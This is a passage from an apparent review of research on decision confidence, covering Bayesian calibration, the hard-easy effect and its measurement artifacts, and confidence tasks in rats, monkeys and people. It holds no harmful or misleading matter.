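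Hangya and colleagues' short proof of this theorem has a gap. They argue that, by the definition of confidence, readings with low confidence cannot be more accurate than readings with high confidence. This is true across the whole experiment, but the theorem is about trials of a single difficulty. In principle, one kind of reading could have a confidence of 0.90 because it occurs mostly on easy trials, but be less accurate on hard trials than another kind with a confidence of 0.70. This can't happen in the standard model, where the odds given above always rise with the size of the reading. It could happen when readings consist of several quantities, which the general theory also allows.

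### A calibrated observer who looks miscalibrated

The last column of the table averages confidence over correct answers and errors, and this average does not match accuracy. On neutral trials the observer is 75% confident but 50% accurate, and so looks seriously overconfident. At s = 2 the observer is 93% confident but 98% accurate, and so looks underconfident. The two are equal when accuracy is about 80%.

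Yet this observer is perfectly calibrated, since confidence equals accuracy at every level of confidence. Both statements are true because a calibration check groups trials by confidence, while the table groups them by mixture. The observer knows the confidence on each trial but not the mixture, so average confidence can be expected to match accuracy only when trials are grouped by confidence.

To match the table's accuracy column, the observer would need to know how far each mixture was from even. After a reading of 1, the right confidence is 0.84 if all mixtures are possible, 0.50 if the observer is told that the mixture was even, and 0.98 if told that it was at either +2 or −2. Without this information, the observer has to average over all the mixtures that could have produced the reading. The average is too high for hard mixtures and too low for easy ones, and these errors cancel over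 the whole experiment.

Drugowitsch and colleagues made this argument in 2014 and called the cause an asymmetry of information between the experimenter and the decision maker. They simulated an observer who judged the direction of moving dots by accumulating evidence until it reached a fixed bound. Motion strength varied at random from trial to trial, and the observer knew only how common each strength was.

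Accuracy depended heavily on the strength of the motion, but the observer's average confidence barely changed with it. Across trials, the correlation between confidence and the accuracy for the trial's motion strength was below 0.35. When Drugowitsch and colleagues plotted accuracy against confidence for a single strength, the line was flat. When they pooled all the strengths, the points lay on the diagonal, as they should for a calibrated observer.

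Their flat lines also mean that this observer, although Bayesian, violates two of the four signatures. At a fixed strength of motion, accuracy is no higher when confidence is high, and confidence is the same on errors as on correct answers. The evidence always has to reach the same bound, so only the time this takes can affect confidence, and for a given strength it takes as long on errors as on correct answers. Decisions about strong motion are faster on average and so are made with more confidence, even when they are wrong. The signatures therefore depend on how the observer decides when to stop collecting evidence, as well as on the noise and the stimuli.

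Drugowitsch and colleagues draw a practical lesson for brain research. Experimenters had sometimes used accuracy at each level of difficulty as a stand-in for a person's or animal's confidence, then looked for neural activity that varied with that accuracy. If accuracy and confidence are only weakly correlated from trial to trial, this is a poor way to find neural activity that reflects confidence.

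### The hard-easy effect

Psychologists had known of a similar pattern for decades before anyone derived it from Bayes' rule. In the usual experiment, people answer general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as which of two countries has more people, and state the probability that they are right on a scale from 50% to 100%. They tend to be overconfident on hard sets of questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. According to Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff drew attention to it in 1977, when they found overconfidence on questions where fewer than about 75% of answers were correct, and underconfidence above that level. The effect still appears in new data, such as the *Normative study of 500 general-knowledge of true-false questions for Russian young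 adults*.

The table above shows the effect in an observer whose reasoning has no fault. Hangya and colleagues therefore warn against treating it as evidence of miscalibration when researchers have sorted the trials by a difficulty that the decision maker could not know. Many researchers had explained the effect by a fault in how people think. Griffin and Tversky, for example, argued that people rely too much on the strength of evidence and too little on its weight.

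Drugowitsch and colleagues suggest a further cause, which does involve an error by the observer. People have to learn how common hard and easy trials are, and this might take far longer than an experiment lasts. Someone who expects a wider range of difficulty than the experiment contains will trust strong readings too much. This error remains when one pools all the trials, unlike the effect of sorting by difficulty.

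Khalvati, Kiani and Rao (2021), in *Bayesian inference with incomplete knowledge explains perceptual confidence*, applied this reasoning to data from two monkeys judging the direction of moving dots. They built a Bayesian model that is not given the strength of the motion on each trial and averages over all possible strengths. After they fitted it to the monkeys' accuracy, the model's confidence was too high for weak motion and too low for strong motion. A small part of the underconfidence arose because the model assumes that every strength of motion is possible, although the experiment used only a few. This hard-easy effect is in the confidence that the model calculated. The monkeys stated no probabilities and could only take or decline a smaller, certain reward.

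Juslin and colleagues described several ways in which measurement alone can produce the effect, without Bayes' rule or a fault in thinking. One involves the limits of the confidence scale, which runs from 50% to 100%. If people answer every question correctly, any random variation in their ratings makes them look underconfident, because they can't give a rating above 100%. The same variation makes them look overconfident if they are right half the time, since they can't go below 50%. In the extreme case, someone who picks ratings at random from the whole scale has an average confidence of 75% on every test, so they are overconfident when their accuracy is below 75% and underconfident when it is above.

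Another cause of the hard-easy effect is that experimenters use the proportion correct both to measure difficulty and to calculate overconfidence, which is average confidence minus the proportion correct. Juslin and colleagues give an example with four groups of answers, all with a true accuracy of 75% and an average confidence of 75%. By chance, the measured accuracy is 80% in two groups and 70% in the other two. The first two then look easy and underconfident by 5 points, and the others look hard and overconfident by 5 points. The data show a perfect hard-easy effect even though average confidence matches true accuracy in every group.

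Juslin and colleagues reviewed studies with two-choice general-knowledge questions and found that the effect almost disappeared when they controlled for these two problems. They also pointed out that experimenters can create overconfidence by choosing unusually misleading questions. A generally reliable clue then leads people to the wrong answer more often than it would outside the laboratory.

Merkle worked out exactly when the effect occurs. Let d be the proportion correct on a test and f the average confidence. A hard-easy effect means that f − d tends to fall as d rises, so that the covariance between them is negative. This covariance is

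cov(d, f − d) = cov(d, f) − var(d)

Merkle's *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence* shows that the correlation between overconfidence (average confidence minus accuracy) and accuracy is always negative if confidence varies less from test to test than accuracy does. In the table for the odour task, for example, average confidence ranges from 0.75 to 0.98, while accuracy ranges from 0.50 to almost 1.

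Confidence usually varies less than accuracy. Merkle considered judges whose inner confidence is perfectly calibrated on each question but who add random error when they report it. If their inner confidence is spread evenly between 50% and 100%, they show a hard-easy effect whenever the variance of this error is below 0.167. Estimates of this variance from real experiments range from 0.015 to 0.03. Even judges who report their confidence without error show the effect, because good luck on a test raises their accuracy without changing their confidence. A student who rushes through a 45-minute experiment in three minutes and gives ratings unrelated to the questions also shows it.

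If both perfect and careless judges show the effect, it cannot favor the Bayesian theory of confidence or any other. Pooling all trials and plotting accuracy against stated confidence is a better check on calibration, because it sorts trials by something the person knows. But random error in the reports also distorts this plot. People who sometimes press 100% by mistake or on a whim will be right on fewer than 100% of those answers, and for the same reason they will be right on more than half of the answers they mark as guesses. A calibration curve that is too flat may therefore come from noisy reporting by someone whose underlying confidence is exactly the probability of being correct.

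## Tests in rats and monkeys

In opt-out tasks, an animal can skip a judgement and take a small but certain reward instead. If it does this mainly on hard trials, it seems to know when it is likely to be wrong.

But Lak, Costa and colleagues (2014), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence*, point out that an animal may also prefer the certain reward because its attention or motivation has dropped. Suppose a monkey pays attention on 80% of the trials of a given difficulty, is right on 85% of those, and guesses on the rest. Its overall accuracy is 78%. If it opts out whenever its attention wanders, its accuracy on the remaining trials is 85%, even though it never weighed the evidence for any particular choice.

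Another drawback of opt-out tasks is that each trial yields either a choice or an opt-out, so nobody can tell whether the animal would have been right on the trials it skipped. These tasks therefore cannot show the folded X, which requires a measure of confidence on both errors and correct answers.

The same ambiguity affects experiments on the brain. Lak and colleagues discuss a 2013 experiment in which Komura and colleagues inactivated the pulvinar, a region deep in the brain, while monkeys categorised visual stimuli. The monkeys opted out more often but categorised as accurately as before. They may have become less confident without seeing any worse, but they may instead have become less willing to take risks, or less attentive. Inattention need not lower measured accuracy if a monkey opts out whenever its attention lapses.

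### A sure bet that comes after the evidence

Kiani and Shadlen (2009), in *Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision by Neurons*, made opting out more informative by offering it late. Two monkeys watched a patch of moving dots for 0.1 to 0.9 seconds and judged the overall direction of motion. They then had to wait before reporting it with an eye movement to one of two targets. On a random half of the trials, a third target appeared during this delay, at least half a second after the dots had gone. Looking at it earned a guaranteed reward about 80% as large as the reward for a right answer. While watching the dots, the monkeys did not know whether the third target would appear, so they had to judge the direction on every trial.

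To get as much juice as possible, a monkey should take the sure target whenever c is below about 0.8. The two monkeys took it more often when the motion was weak or brief. At almost every strength and duration of motion, they were also more accurate when they turned it down than when it was not offered. Kiani and Shadlen found the same gain in accuracy when they repeated identical sequences of dots. The monkeys were therefore responding to something that varied from trial to trial within their own brains, not just avoiding displays they had learned to recognise as hard.

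*Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination* (2018) reports the same gain in accuracy, again in two monkeys. It cites the gain and earlier quantitative analyses as evidence that the sure bets do not reflect lapses of attention. The inattentive monkey in the example above would also show a gain, so the gain alone does not rule out lapses, though its size is more informative.

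In Kiani and Shadlen's model, evidence builds up until it reaches a bound or the dots disappear. The monkey takes the sure target if the probability of being right, given the evidence and the time elapsed, is below a fixed level. They fitted the model's three parameters to the frequency of sure bets and to accuracy on the trials without a sure target. With those parameters, the model predicted accuracy on the trials where the monkeys turned the sure target down, accounting for 95% of the variance. A theory based on lapses would have to predict the gain in accuracy equally well at each motion strength and duration.

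Kiani and Shadlen also recorded from 70 neurons in the lateral intraparietal area, a part of the brain that helps to plan eye movements. Each neuron responds to a particular location, and the experimenters placed one of the two direction targets there. The neuron's firing rose before the monkey chose that target and fell before it chose the other. On trials where the monkey went on to choose the sure target, firing stayed at an intermediate level, even before the sure target appeared.

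Firing rates varied too little from trial to trial for the intermediate average to have come from mixing trials with high firing and trials with low firing. For the same strength and direction of motion, the monkey was also more likely to take the sure target when firing happened to be closer to the intermediate level. Kiani and Shadlen conclude that the same neurons carry both the developing choice and the confidence in it.

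Yeung and Summerfield note that neural activity during the delay after the dots disappeared independently influenced whether the monkey chose the sure bet, so the evidence behind confidence may not come only from the period when the monkey was watching them.

### Letting rats abandon a trial

In 2008, Adam Kepecs and colleagues measured both a rat's choice and its confidence in that choice on the same trial, using an odour task like the one in the examples above. The rats chose the left or right port according to the dominant odour. In one version of the task, the reward was delayed, and the rats could either wait for it or express doubt by abandoning the trial and starting another.

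Their willingness to stay followed the folded X, although nothing had yet told them which choices were errors.

Kepecs and colleagues found the same pattern in the firing of many neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that helps animals predict rewards. According to Yeung and Summerfield, before the rat learned the outcome, these neurons fired differently after correct choices than after errors, even when the mixtures were equally difficult. The rewards on previous trials could not explain the difference. A model in which two running totals of evidence race towards a bound could explain it, if confidence depended on the gap between the totals at the moment of decision.

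### How long a rat should wait

Abandoning a trial, like taking a sure bet, gives only a yes-or-no measure of confidence. Lak and colleagues obtained a graded measure by recording how long rats would wait for a reward. Ten rats sniffed mixtures of two odours, mirror-image forms of the same molecule. The ratios were 20:80, 40:60, 44:56, 50:50 and their reverses, in random order. After choosing the left or right port, the rat had to keep its snout there to wait for a drop of water, which came after 0.5 to 8 seconds if the choice was correct. An error brought neither water nor a signal, so the rat had to decide when to give up and start a new trial.

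If the water arrives after two seconds, the experimenter learns only that the rat was willing to wait that long. Lak and colleagues therefore withheld the water on 10–15% of correct trials, called catch trials, to measure how long the rats would wait after a correct choice. Error trials gave the same measure for wrong choices.

To work out the best waiting time, Lak and colleagues started from the distribution of delays. Leaving aside the first half-second, the delays were approximately exponential, with a mean τ of 1.5 seconds. With exponential delays, if a reward is coming, its rate of arrival stays at 1/τ however long the rat has already waited.

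But the rat doesn't know whether a reward is on its way. The longer it waits without water, the more likely it is that the choice was wrong. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the choice was right after t seconds without a reward is

c(t) = c e^(−t/τ) / (1 − c + c e^(−t/τ))

Here c is the rat's confidence when it arrives at the port, and e^(−t/τ) is the probability that a reward, if one is coming, takes longer than t to arrive. At time t, the rat's expected rate of reward is c(t)/τ.

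Leaving has a value too, because the rat can start a new trial. Lak and colleagues write κ for this value, measured as the average rate of reward over the session. The rat should leave when c(t)/τ has fallen to κ, which is when c(t) = κτ. Solving for t gives the best waiting time:

t = τ ln[ (c / (1 − c)) × ((1 − κτ) / (κτ)) ]

The equation is easier to follow in terms of odds. The odds that the choice was right start at c to 1 − c and shrink by a constant factor with each second the rat waits. The rat should leave when the odds reach κτ to 1 − κτ.

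Suppose κτ is 0.2, so with τ = 1.5 seconds, leaving is worth one reward every 7.5 seconds. The rat should then leave when the odds have fallen to 1 to 4. At a confidence of 0.9, the odds start at 9 to 1 and have to shrink by a factor of 36. The wait is 1.5 times the natural logarithm of 36, or 5.4 seconds. At a confidence of 0.6, the odds start at 1.5 to 1 and have to shrink by a factor of 6, which takes 2.7 seconds.

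| Confidence (c) | Best wait if κτ = 0.2 | Best wait if κτ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.1 s | 3.3 s |
| 0.60 | 2.7 s | 3.9 s |
| 0.75 | 3.7 s | 4.9 s |
| 0.90 | 5.4 s | 6.6 s |
| 0.95 | 6.5 s | 7.7 s |

Halving κ, the value of leaving, makes every wait 1.2 seconds longer, whatever the confidence. Changing κ therefore shifts all waiting times equally, and the differences between trials depend only on confidence and τ. Experimenters can use these differences to separate confidence from general impatience, which is hard to do with an opt-out task.

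The waiting time rises linearly with the log odds of being right, as Peirce and Jastrow proposed for their own ratings in 1884. Because the best wait always rises with confidence, waiting times should also show the folded X. With uniform stimuli and κτ = 0.2, the average wait is 4.2 seconds on even mixtures. At s = σ, it is 5.7 seconds after correct choices and 3.4 seconds after errors.

The real task was slightly less favourable to long waits, because no reward came after 8 seconds and even correct choices went unrewarded on catch trials. This changes the best waiting times a little, but a rat should still never wait longer after a less confident choice.

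Mice foraging for water face a similar problem in *Reward-reset interval timing drives patch foraging decisions through neural state transitions* (2025). They decide when to leave a port where water becomes scarcer over time, and the experimenters vary how quickly a second port gives reward. The best time to leave depends on the second port's reward rate, just as it depends on κ in the odour task, though the mice have no uncertain stimulus to judge.

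### What the waiting times showed

Lak and colleagues collected 68,243 trials and estimated each rat's noise, σ, from its psychometric function. The noise was about 18 percentage points of the mixture, so a 60:40 mixture lies about 0.6σ from the boundary and an 80:20 mixture about 1.7σ. They calculated confidence as Φ(|x|/σ), the formula for uniform stimuli. The seven mixtures they used would give somewhat different probabilities but rank the readings in the same order.

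They fitted the remaining parameter, κ, to the overall distribution of waiting times. Based on earlier studies, they set the error in the rats' sense of time at 30% of the time elapsed. With these values fixed, the model predicted how waiting time should vary with the mixture and the outcome.

The rats' behaviour closely matched three predictions. Accuracy rose with waiting time, from chance after the shortest waits to nearly perfect after the longest. Lak and colleagues also found that the psychometric function was steeper for the longest 30% of waits than for the rest in all ten rats. The waits also showed the folded X pattern.

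Rats also tended to wait slightly longer after a correct trial or a long wait, and the effect of the previous outcome was significant in seven of the ten rats. This suggests that they kept adjusting their expectations about rewards, but these adjustments did not significantly change how waiting depended on confidence.

### Silencing the orbitofrontal cortex

Neurons whose activity varies with confidence might play no part in how confidence affects the rat's behavior. To test this, Lak and colleagues infused muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, into the orbitofrontal cortex of four rats. On other days they infused salt water or gave no infusion.

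The rats judged the odours as accurately as before, and their average waiting time stayed the same, except in one rat. But the waiting times were now a much weaker guide to whether a choice was right. The psychometric functions for long and short waits were almost equally steep, and both arms of the folded X became flatter. Lak and colleagues describe the dependence of waiting time on difficulty and outcome as significantly reduced, so some of it may have remained.

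With this region silenced, the rats were still willing to wait, but they matched their waiting less closely to the quality of the decision. Their waits became shorter after correct choices and longer after errors. Silencing this region can make animals impulsive or less motivated to wait for a reward, but either effect should have shortened all the waits, as a rise in κ does.

The drug's effect also depended on where it was delivered. In five of the nine rats that Lak and colleagues operated on, the tubes that delivered the drug missed the target. In two of these rats, the tubes reached into the piriform cortex, which processes smells, and the drug impaired odour judgements. In the other three, the tubes lay outside the relevant part of the orbitofrontal cortex, and the drug affected neither accuracy nor the pattern of waiting.

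These results don't show that the orbitofrontal cortex computes confidence. Lak and colleagues think it more likely that the regions that make the choice also compute confidence and pass it to the orbitofrontal cortex. That would fit Kiani and Shadlen's finding that one group of neurons represents both the choice and the confidence in it.

### Beyond odours

Masset, Ott and colleagues (2020), in *Behavior- and Modality-General Representation of Confidence in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, recorded from rats that judged both odours and sounds. Single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex signalled confidence the same way for both senses, which makes it less likely that they were responding to some feature of an odour that happens to go with easy trials. The neurons' activity predicted how long the rat would wait and how the outcome would change its later choices.

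In a follow-up, many inhibitory neurons became active just as rats decided to give up waiting, according to a project report from the DFG, a German research funder. These neurons may help turn a signal about confidence into the act of leaving.

Rats judging visual stimuli produced a different result. In *Contributions of anterior cingulate cortex and basolateral amygdala to decision confidence*, Stolyarova, Rakhshan and colleagues (2019) trained rats to report whether stripes on a touchscreen were horizontal or vertical, and added visual noise to make the task harder. Correct choices earned a sugar pellet 70% of the time, after a variable delay. The rats could wait for the pellet or start again.

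The rats waited 4.7 seconds longer on average after correct choices than after errors. As the stripes became clearer and accuracy rose from 69% to 80%, they waited longer after correct choices, as expected. But they also waited longer after errors, whereas the folded X predicts shorter waits. This is the double-increase pattern, in which confidence rises with discriminability whether or not the choice is right. Among patches of equal clarity, waiting time was only weakly related to accuracy, with a correlation of 0.19 for the two clearer levels and close to zero for the noisiest.

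The two tasks create difficulty in different ways. An odour mixture is hard to judge when it is nearly even, because it is then close to the boundary between the two categories. The stripes in every patch were clearly horizontal or vertical by design, but the reliability of the stimulus varied. A rat may be able to see that a patch is noisy without knowing which way its stripes run. If so, the same internal evidence can justify different levels of confidence on different trials, which violates one of the assumptions behind the folded X. Stolyarova and colleagues therefore do not take its absence as proof that waiting fails to measure confidence. Their result does show that the folded X isn't a general feature of how rats wait.

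Stolyarova and colleagues also used a virus to make neurons in one of two brain regions sensitive to a drug that silences them. When they silenced the anterior cingulate cortex, near the midline at the front of the brain, the rats judged the stripes as well as before, but clarity had little effect on how long they waited. Silencing the basolateral amygdala, which has a role in learning about rewards, shortened waits by an average of 4.6 seconds, and by about the same amount at every level of clarity, as if the value of leaving had risen. Of the two regions, only the anterior cingulate cortex therefore seemed necessary for adjusting the wait to the evidence.

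Monkeys show the folded X in a version of the waiting task. In *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection* (Cai, Jin and colleagues, 2022), monkeys chose the sharper or the blurrier of two pictures, then kept a hand on the screen for as long as they were willing to wait. Two monkeys in a brain stimulation experiment showed the folded X in their waits under sham stimulation.

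A single magnetic pulse to the prefrontal cortex, 0.1 seconds after the pictures appeared, removed this pattern without changing accuracy or average waiting time. A pulse 0.1 seconds after the choice did not remove it, so the prefrontal cortex seems to contribute while the monkey is still judging the pictures. In rats, by contrast, the orbitofrontal neurons carry their signal while the animal waits.

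Cai and colleagues also tested four monkeys on a memory task, in which the animals chose which of two frames came earlier in a video. Waiting time predicted accuracy in both the perceptual and memory tasks. But the days when a monkey's waiting time predicted accuracy especially well in the perceptual task were not the days when it did so in the memory task, which suggests that the two kinds of confidence depend partly on different processes.

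### Learned rewards or self-assessment

Animals wait longer for likely rewards even when they have nothing difficult to judge. *Behavioural Correlate of Choice Confidence in a Discrete Trial Paradigm* (2011) found that they stay longer at a spout that pays out more often. In *Temporal dynamics of choice behavior in rats and humans* (2016), rats and humans spent more time on an option after learning that it paid more often than the alternative. An animal could therefore wait a long time just because it has learned to expect a reward, without assessing its own decision.

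The waiting-time formula already includes expected reward, because c is the probability that water will come, so the question is how the animal forms this expectation. A rat that had learned only how often each mixture was rewarded would not show the folded X, but Lak and colleagues' rats did. Rewards on recent trials shifted their waiting times slightly but did not produce the pattern.

Another possible cue is the time taken to decide, since fast decisions are often more accurate. Lak and colleagues' rats sniffed for almost the same time whatever the mixture, so they could have learned little from this cue. Cai and colleagues' monkeys were somewhat more accurate when they responded quickly, but their waiting times were not normally correlated with their response times. A weak correlation appeared only after the magnetic pulse, perhaps because the monkeys used response time when they had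 lost a better cue. Stolyarova and colleagues' rats did wait longer after faster responses. They may have used response time as a cue, or strong evidence may have made them both faster and more confident.

It is much harder to rule out learning based on the internal evidence itself, as in the rat with stored values described earlier. Kiani and Shadlen accept that this kind of associative learning, applied to the activity of parietal neurons, could explain their monkeys' sure bets. They see no need for a separate process in which the monkey reflects on its own thinking. *Reward-based training of recurrent neural networks for cognitive and value-based tasks* (2017) supports this view by showing that an artificial neural network can learn the sure-bet task from reward alone.

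Such learning is compatible with the Bayesian definition, because the learned value equals c. But it weakens the case that these animals assess their own decisions as a person might, because the folded X would look the same whether the animal calculated c from its knowledge of the noise or remembered how similar trials had turned out.

One way to distinguish confidence from a learned average reward is to compare stimuli that have been rewarded equally often but produce different confidence. From nine combinations of contrast and clarity, Stolyarova and colleagues picked two for each rat that had matching accuracy but different average waits. They then reversed the rule, so that horizontal stripes now required the response that had been correct for vertical ones. Rats tested with the stimulus that had produced longer waits learned the new rule faster, which is hard to explain if rats had learned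 only an average reward for each stimulus. But the experimenters chose the pairs because the waits differed, and with nine stimuli to choose from, some of that difference could have been due to chance. Equal accuracy with unequal confidence is also hard to reconcile with the view that confidence is a well-calibrated probability.

Another test is whether learning transfers between tasks. In *Reinforcement biases subsequent perceptual decisions when confidence is low* (2020), rats judged odours and sounds in random order. The outcome of a difficult sound judgement affected their next odour judgement, and vice versa. The rats therefore applied what they learned from an uncertain trial across both senses, and they probably learned the value of going left or right. However, they had plenty of practice with both senses, so they could have learned separately how much reward to expect from strong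 evidence in each.

Mice can adjust to how reliable a cue is, and reward feedback alone doesn't explain this. Marmur, Rajabi and colleagues (2026), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to context-dependent timing under ambiguity*, had mice listen for a change in a sound. Between blocks, they changed how reliably the sounds predicted a reward but kept the sounds the same. The mice responded later when the sounds were less reliable, and their timing depended on the statistics of the sounds as well as on past rewards. Inactivating the orbitofrontal cortex weakened this adjustment. But the mice were waiting before they responded, perhaps to gather more evidence, so the delay doesn't measure their confidence in a choice already made.

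A stronger test is to teach rats new associations and see how soon their confidence becomes accurate. A rat that relied on stored values for each kind of reading would need time to build them up, but a rat with a general method for estimating c could apply it while still learning. Christensen, Ott and colleagues (2022), in *Rats employ a task general strategy to report calibrated confidence during learning*, compared rats learning new associations with a model that reaches calibrated confidence by statistical inference. They concluded that the rats use a general strategy and that their confidence is calibrated even during learning.

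## Tests in people

In experiments for the thesis, Sanders had people do the same waiting task as rats and then rate their confidence. They waited longer for a possible reward after correct choices than after errors, and their waiting times correlated strongly with their ratings. This makes it more plausible that a rat's waiting time measures something like what people call confidence. Sanders and colleagues then used ratings alone to look for all four patterns in people.

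### Which ear hears more clicks

Five adults did the click task. They had up to three seconds to press a button for the ear with the faster stream, and the press stopped the clicks. They then rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and learned whether they had been right. After two training sessions of an hour each, the experimenters adjusted the difficulty so that each listener was right about 80% of the time. The listeners completed 22,427 trials in all.

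The clicks came at random times, so the stream with the lower rate could by chance produce more clicks before the listener answered. Sanders and colleagues therefore measured discriminability from the clicks the listener actually heard, dividing the difference between the two ears by the total. For example, 65 clicks in one ear and 35 in the other give 0.30.

Accuracy rose with the rating. Among trials of equal difficulty, listeners were right more often when they gave a 4 or 5 than when they gave a lower rating. Trials with no difference between the ears received an average rating of about 3. The folded X appeared in every listener's ratings.

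However, the size of the effect varied between listeners. In an earlier analysis of four listeners, reported in the thesis, Sanders fitted a straight line to each person's ratings on errors. Between an even split and a split of 65 to 35, the line fell by about half a point for one listener and by more than two points for another. The smallest fall was only just statistically significant.

Sanders analysed a fifth listener separately because this person mostly chose the ear that received the first click. When both streams had the same rate, the first click predicted 74% of this listener's choices. The patterns still persisted, which suggests that they don't depend on weighing all the evidence as the experimenter intended.

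### Could listeners have judged by their own speed?

Listeners answered more slowly when the evidence was weak, and they gave their slower answers lower confidence ratings. They might therefore have used a simple rule, such as giving a high rating whenever they had answered quickly.

Sanders and colleagues rejected this explanation because ratings still varied with discriminability among answers that took equally long. As trials became easier, ratings on errors fell in every listener, but reaction times on errors showed no consistent pattern across listeners. If listeners had based their ratings only on speed, the ratings would have been inconsistent too.

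This argument rules out reaction time as the only basis for the ratings, but listeners could still have combined it with other evidence.

### Fitting the model

Sanders and colleagues also tested whether the definition could predict the ratings quantitatively. They estimated each listener's noise from the psychometric function, simulated about 10 million trials with the stimuli the listener had heard, and calculated confidence at each reading as the share of choices that were correct.

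The calculated confidence was a probability between 0.5 and 1, so they converted it into a rating by percentile. If a listener gave a 5 on 30% of trials, for example, the highest 30% of the simulated confidence values became 5s. The next highest values became 4s, in the same proportion as the listener's own 4s, and so on.

Sanders and colleagues call this model parameter-free because they did not fit it to the way ratings varied with the stimulus or the outcome. It still takes the overall frequency of each rating from the data, so it is guaranteed to match those frequencies. The test is whether the model assigns the ratings to the right trials, and it predicted the main trends well.

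The listeners' ratings were less closely tied to difficulty and outcome than the model's. Sanders and colleagues therefore added one parameter, α, which they call confidence reporting efficacy:

c_α = αc + (1 − α)η

Here c is the calculated confidence on the trial, and η is a confidence value drawn at random from the whole simulation. If c is 0.95, η is 0.60 and α is 0.57, the noisy confidence is 0.80. The reports follow the calculation exactly when α is 1 and are unrelated to it when α is 0. The best-fitting values of α for the five listeners ranged from 0.49 to 0.72 and averaged 0.57.

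An α of 0.57 does not mean that 57% of the ratings were correct. Sanders and colleagues warn against this reading, because the random values come from the listener's own distribution of ratings and so will often produce the right rating by luck. The formula gives a better idea of the size of the noise. Since c and η vary equally and independently, the correlation between the noisy and the noise-free confidence is

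α / √(α² + (1 − α)²)

This is 0.80 for the average listener, and it ranges from 0.69 to 0.93 across the five.

The parameter α measures how closely the reports follow the model, but it can't be used to tell where the noise comes from. It will be lower if a listener presses the wrong key, gradually becomes stricter about giving a 5, or uses something other than the Bayesian probability.

The good fit also does not show that listeners calculated a probability. In the model, each listener's noise was the same on every trial, so a larger reading always meant a higher probability of being correct. Because the percentile method uses only the order of the confidence values, the model's predictions without α would have been identical if it had used the size of the reading instead of a probability. Xue (2024) makes a related criticism of the signatures and adds that some do not always hold in real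 data.

### What does a rating of 3 mean?

On neutral trials, the predicted average confidence is 0.75, because pure noise often looks like evidence. Sanders and colleagues treat the listeners' average rating of 3 as agreement with this prediction. The two numbers match if a rating of 1 stands for a probability of 0.5, a rating of 5 stands for 1, and the steps between them are equal. But the listeners were told only that 1 meant a random guess and 5 meant high confidence.

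A Bayesian observer could use the scale in many other ways. With uniform stimuli, confidence on neutral trials is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. An observer who moves up one rating at 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 will give each rating on a fifth of these trials and average 3.0. A more cautious observer, with boundaries at 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.97, will average 2.3. A more generous one, with boundaries at 0.55, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, will average 3.7. On any given trial, all three have the same confidence, so an average rating of 3 neither confirms nor refutes the figure of 0.75.

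The average is still informative, because listeners who recognised neutral trials as pure guesses should have rated them 1. The percentile method also gives a fairer test than the linear scale. It predicts where neutral trials should rank among all the listener's trials, and this prediction depends on how often the listener uses each rating.

Calibration has the same problem. If an experimenter replaced each rating with the share of choices that were correct at that rating, Peirce's mark of 0 would mean a probability of 0.62 and his mark of 3 would mean 0.97. He would then be perfectly calibrated on those judgements by construction. This works for any report that rises with accuracy, even one based on reaction time. To test calibration, an experimenter has to fix the meaning of the ratings in advance or ask for probabilities.

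The other two patterns, the folded X and the split between psychometric functions, are better evidence than the rating of 3, provided that people keep the boundaries between ratings in the same place throughout. The standard model predicts that the whole distribution of confidence on errors, not just its average, moves down as trials become easier. If someone never gives a lower rating for higher confidence, their average rating on errors then cannot rise, wherever the boundaries lie. Higher ratings should also still go with higher accuracy at a fixed difficulty.

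In *Decision confidence as a mapping of bayesian posterior belief*, Paz, Salles and Sigman compared several ways of converting a Bayesian probability into a reported confidence. Across several two-choice tasks, a linear rescaling fitted the distributions of reports best. This lends some support to the idea that equal steps between ratings reflect equal steps in probability. But every conversion they compared started from the Bayesian probability, so the result cannot show that people's reports are based on it.

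### Which country has more people?

The five listeners had plenty of practice and could have learned from the feedback how confident to be. Sanders and colleagues therefore gave 27 untrained people a quiz without feedback. Each question showed the names of two countries, and people had three seconds to choose the one with the larger population before rating their confidence from 1 to 5. On a tenth of the trials, they instead typed the names they had seen, which checked that they had read them.

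Most people completed only 100 to 150 trials, so the main analysis pooled 3,450 trials from everyone. As in the click task, when the populations differed more, people were more confident in correct answers and less confident in errors. The percentile model captured these trends, and adding α improved the fit only slightly.

Here the noise is very unlikely to have come from the senses, because people read the names correctly and had to compare quantities from memory. This suggests that the folded X is not limited to blurred or faint stimuli.

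However, pooling people's data can create a folded X that no individual shows. Suppose half the people know little geography and give a confidence rating of 2 on every question, while the other half know a lot and give a 4 on every question. On pairs of nearly equal countries, both groups guess, so the average rating is 3 for correct answers and errors alike. On easy pairs, the first group is right 75% of the time and the second 98%. Most errors then come from the first group, so the average rating falls to 2.1 on errors and rises to 3.1 on correct answers.

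Ruling this out requires individual data. The pattern also appeared in one person who completed 1,200 trials, and in an example Sanders gives from an earlier analysis of 21 people. But most people in that analysis had too few trials for their individual results to be significant, so the quiz gives weaker evidence than the click task about how any one person's confidence works.

It also illustrates why ratings are hard to interpret. When people gave a 5, they were right 78.6% of the time. They were badly overconfident if a 5 means certainty, but may not have been if it means "as sure as I get in this quiz", since accuracy was only 82.3% on the easiest fifth of the questions.

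Sanders and colleagues conclude that the feeling of confidence and the posterior probability of being correct could serve the same function for the decision maker, and that their data can be explained without assuming an error-prone shortcut. But they suspect that the statistical calculation supplies only a first estimate, which context and social influences can change. This would help explain why confidence sometimes departs from accuracy, but it also makes the theory harder to refute, as do Meyniel and colleagues' explanations.

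### Rating a choice one second later

People sometimes realise they have made a mistake, but a scale that begins at "random guess" doesn't let them report it. Desender, Boldt and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence predicts speed-accuracy tradeoff for subsequent decisions*, used a six-point scale from "certainly wrong" to "certainly correct". In their first experiment, which included 28 people in the analysis, participants judged whether a cloud of dots was moving left or right. The share of dots moving together was 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 40%, in random order.

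After each choice, people waited a second before rating it. In some blocks the screen was blank during that second, and in others the same motion continued. People received no feedback during the main experiment.

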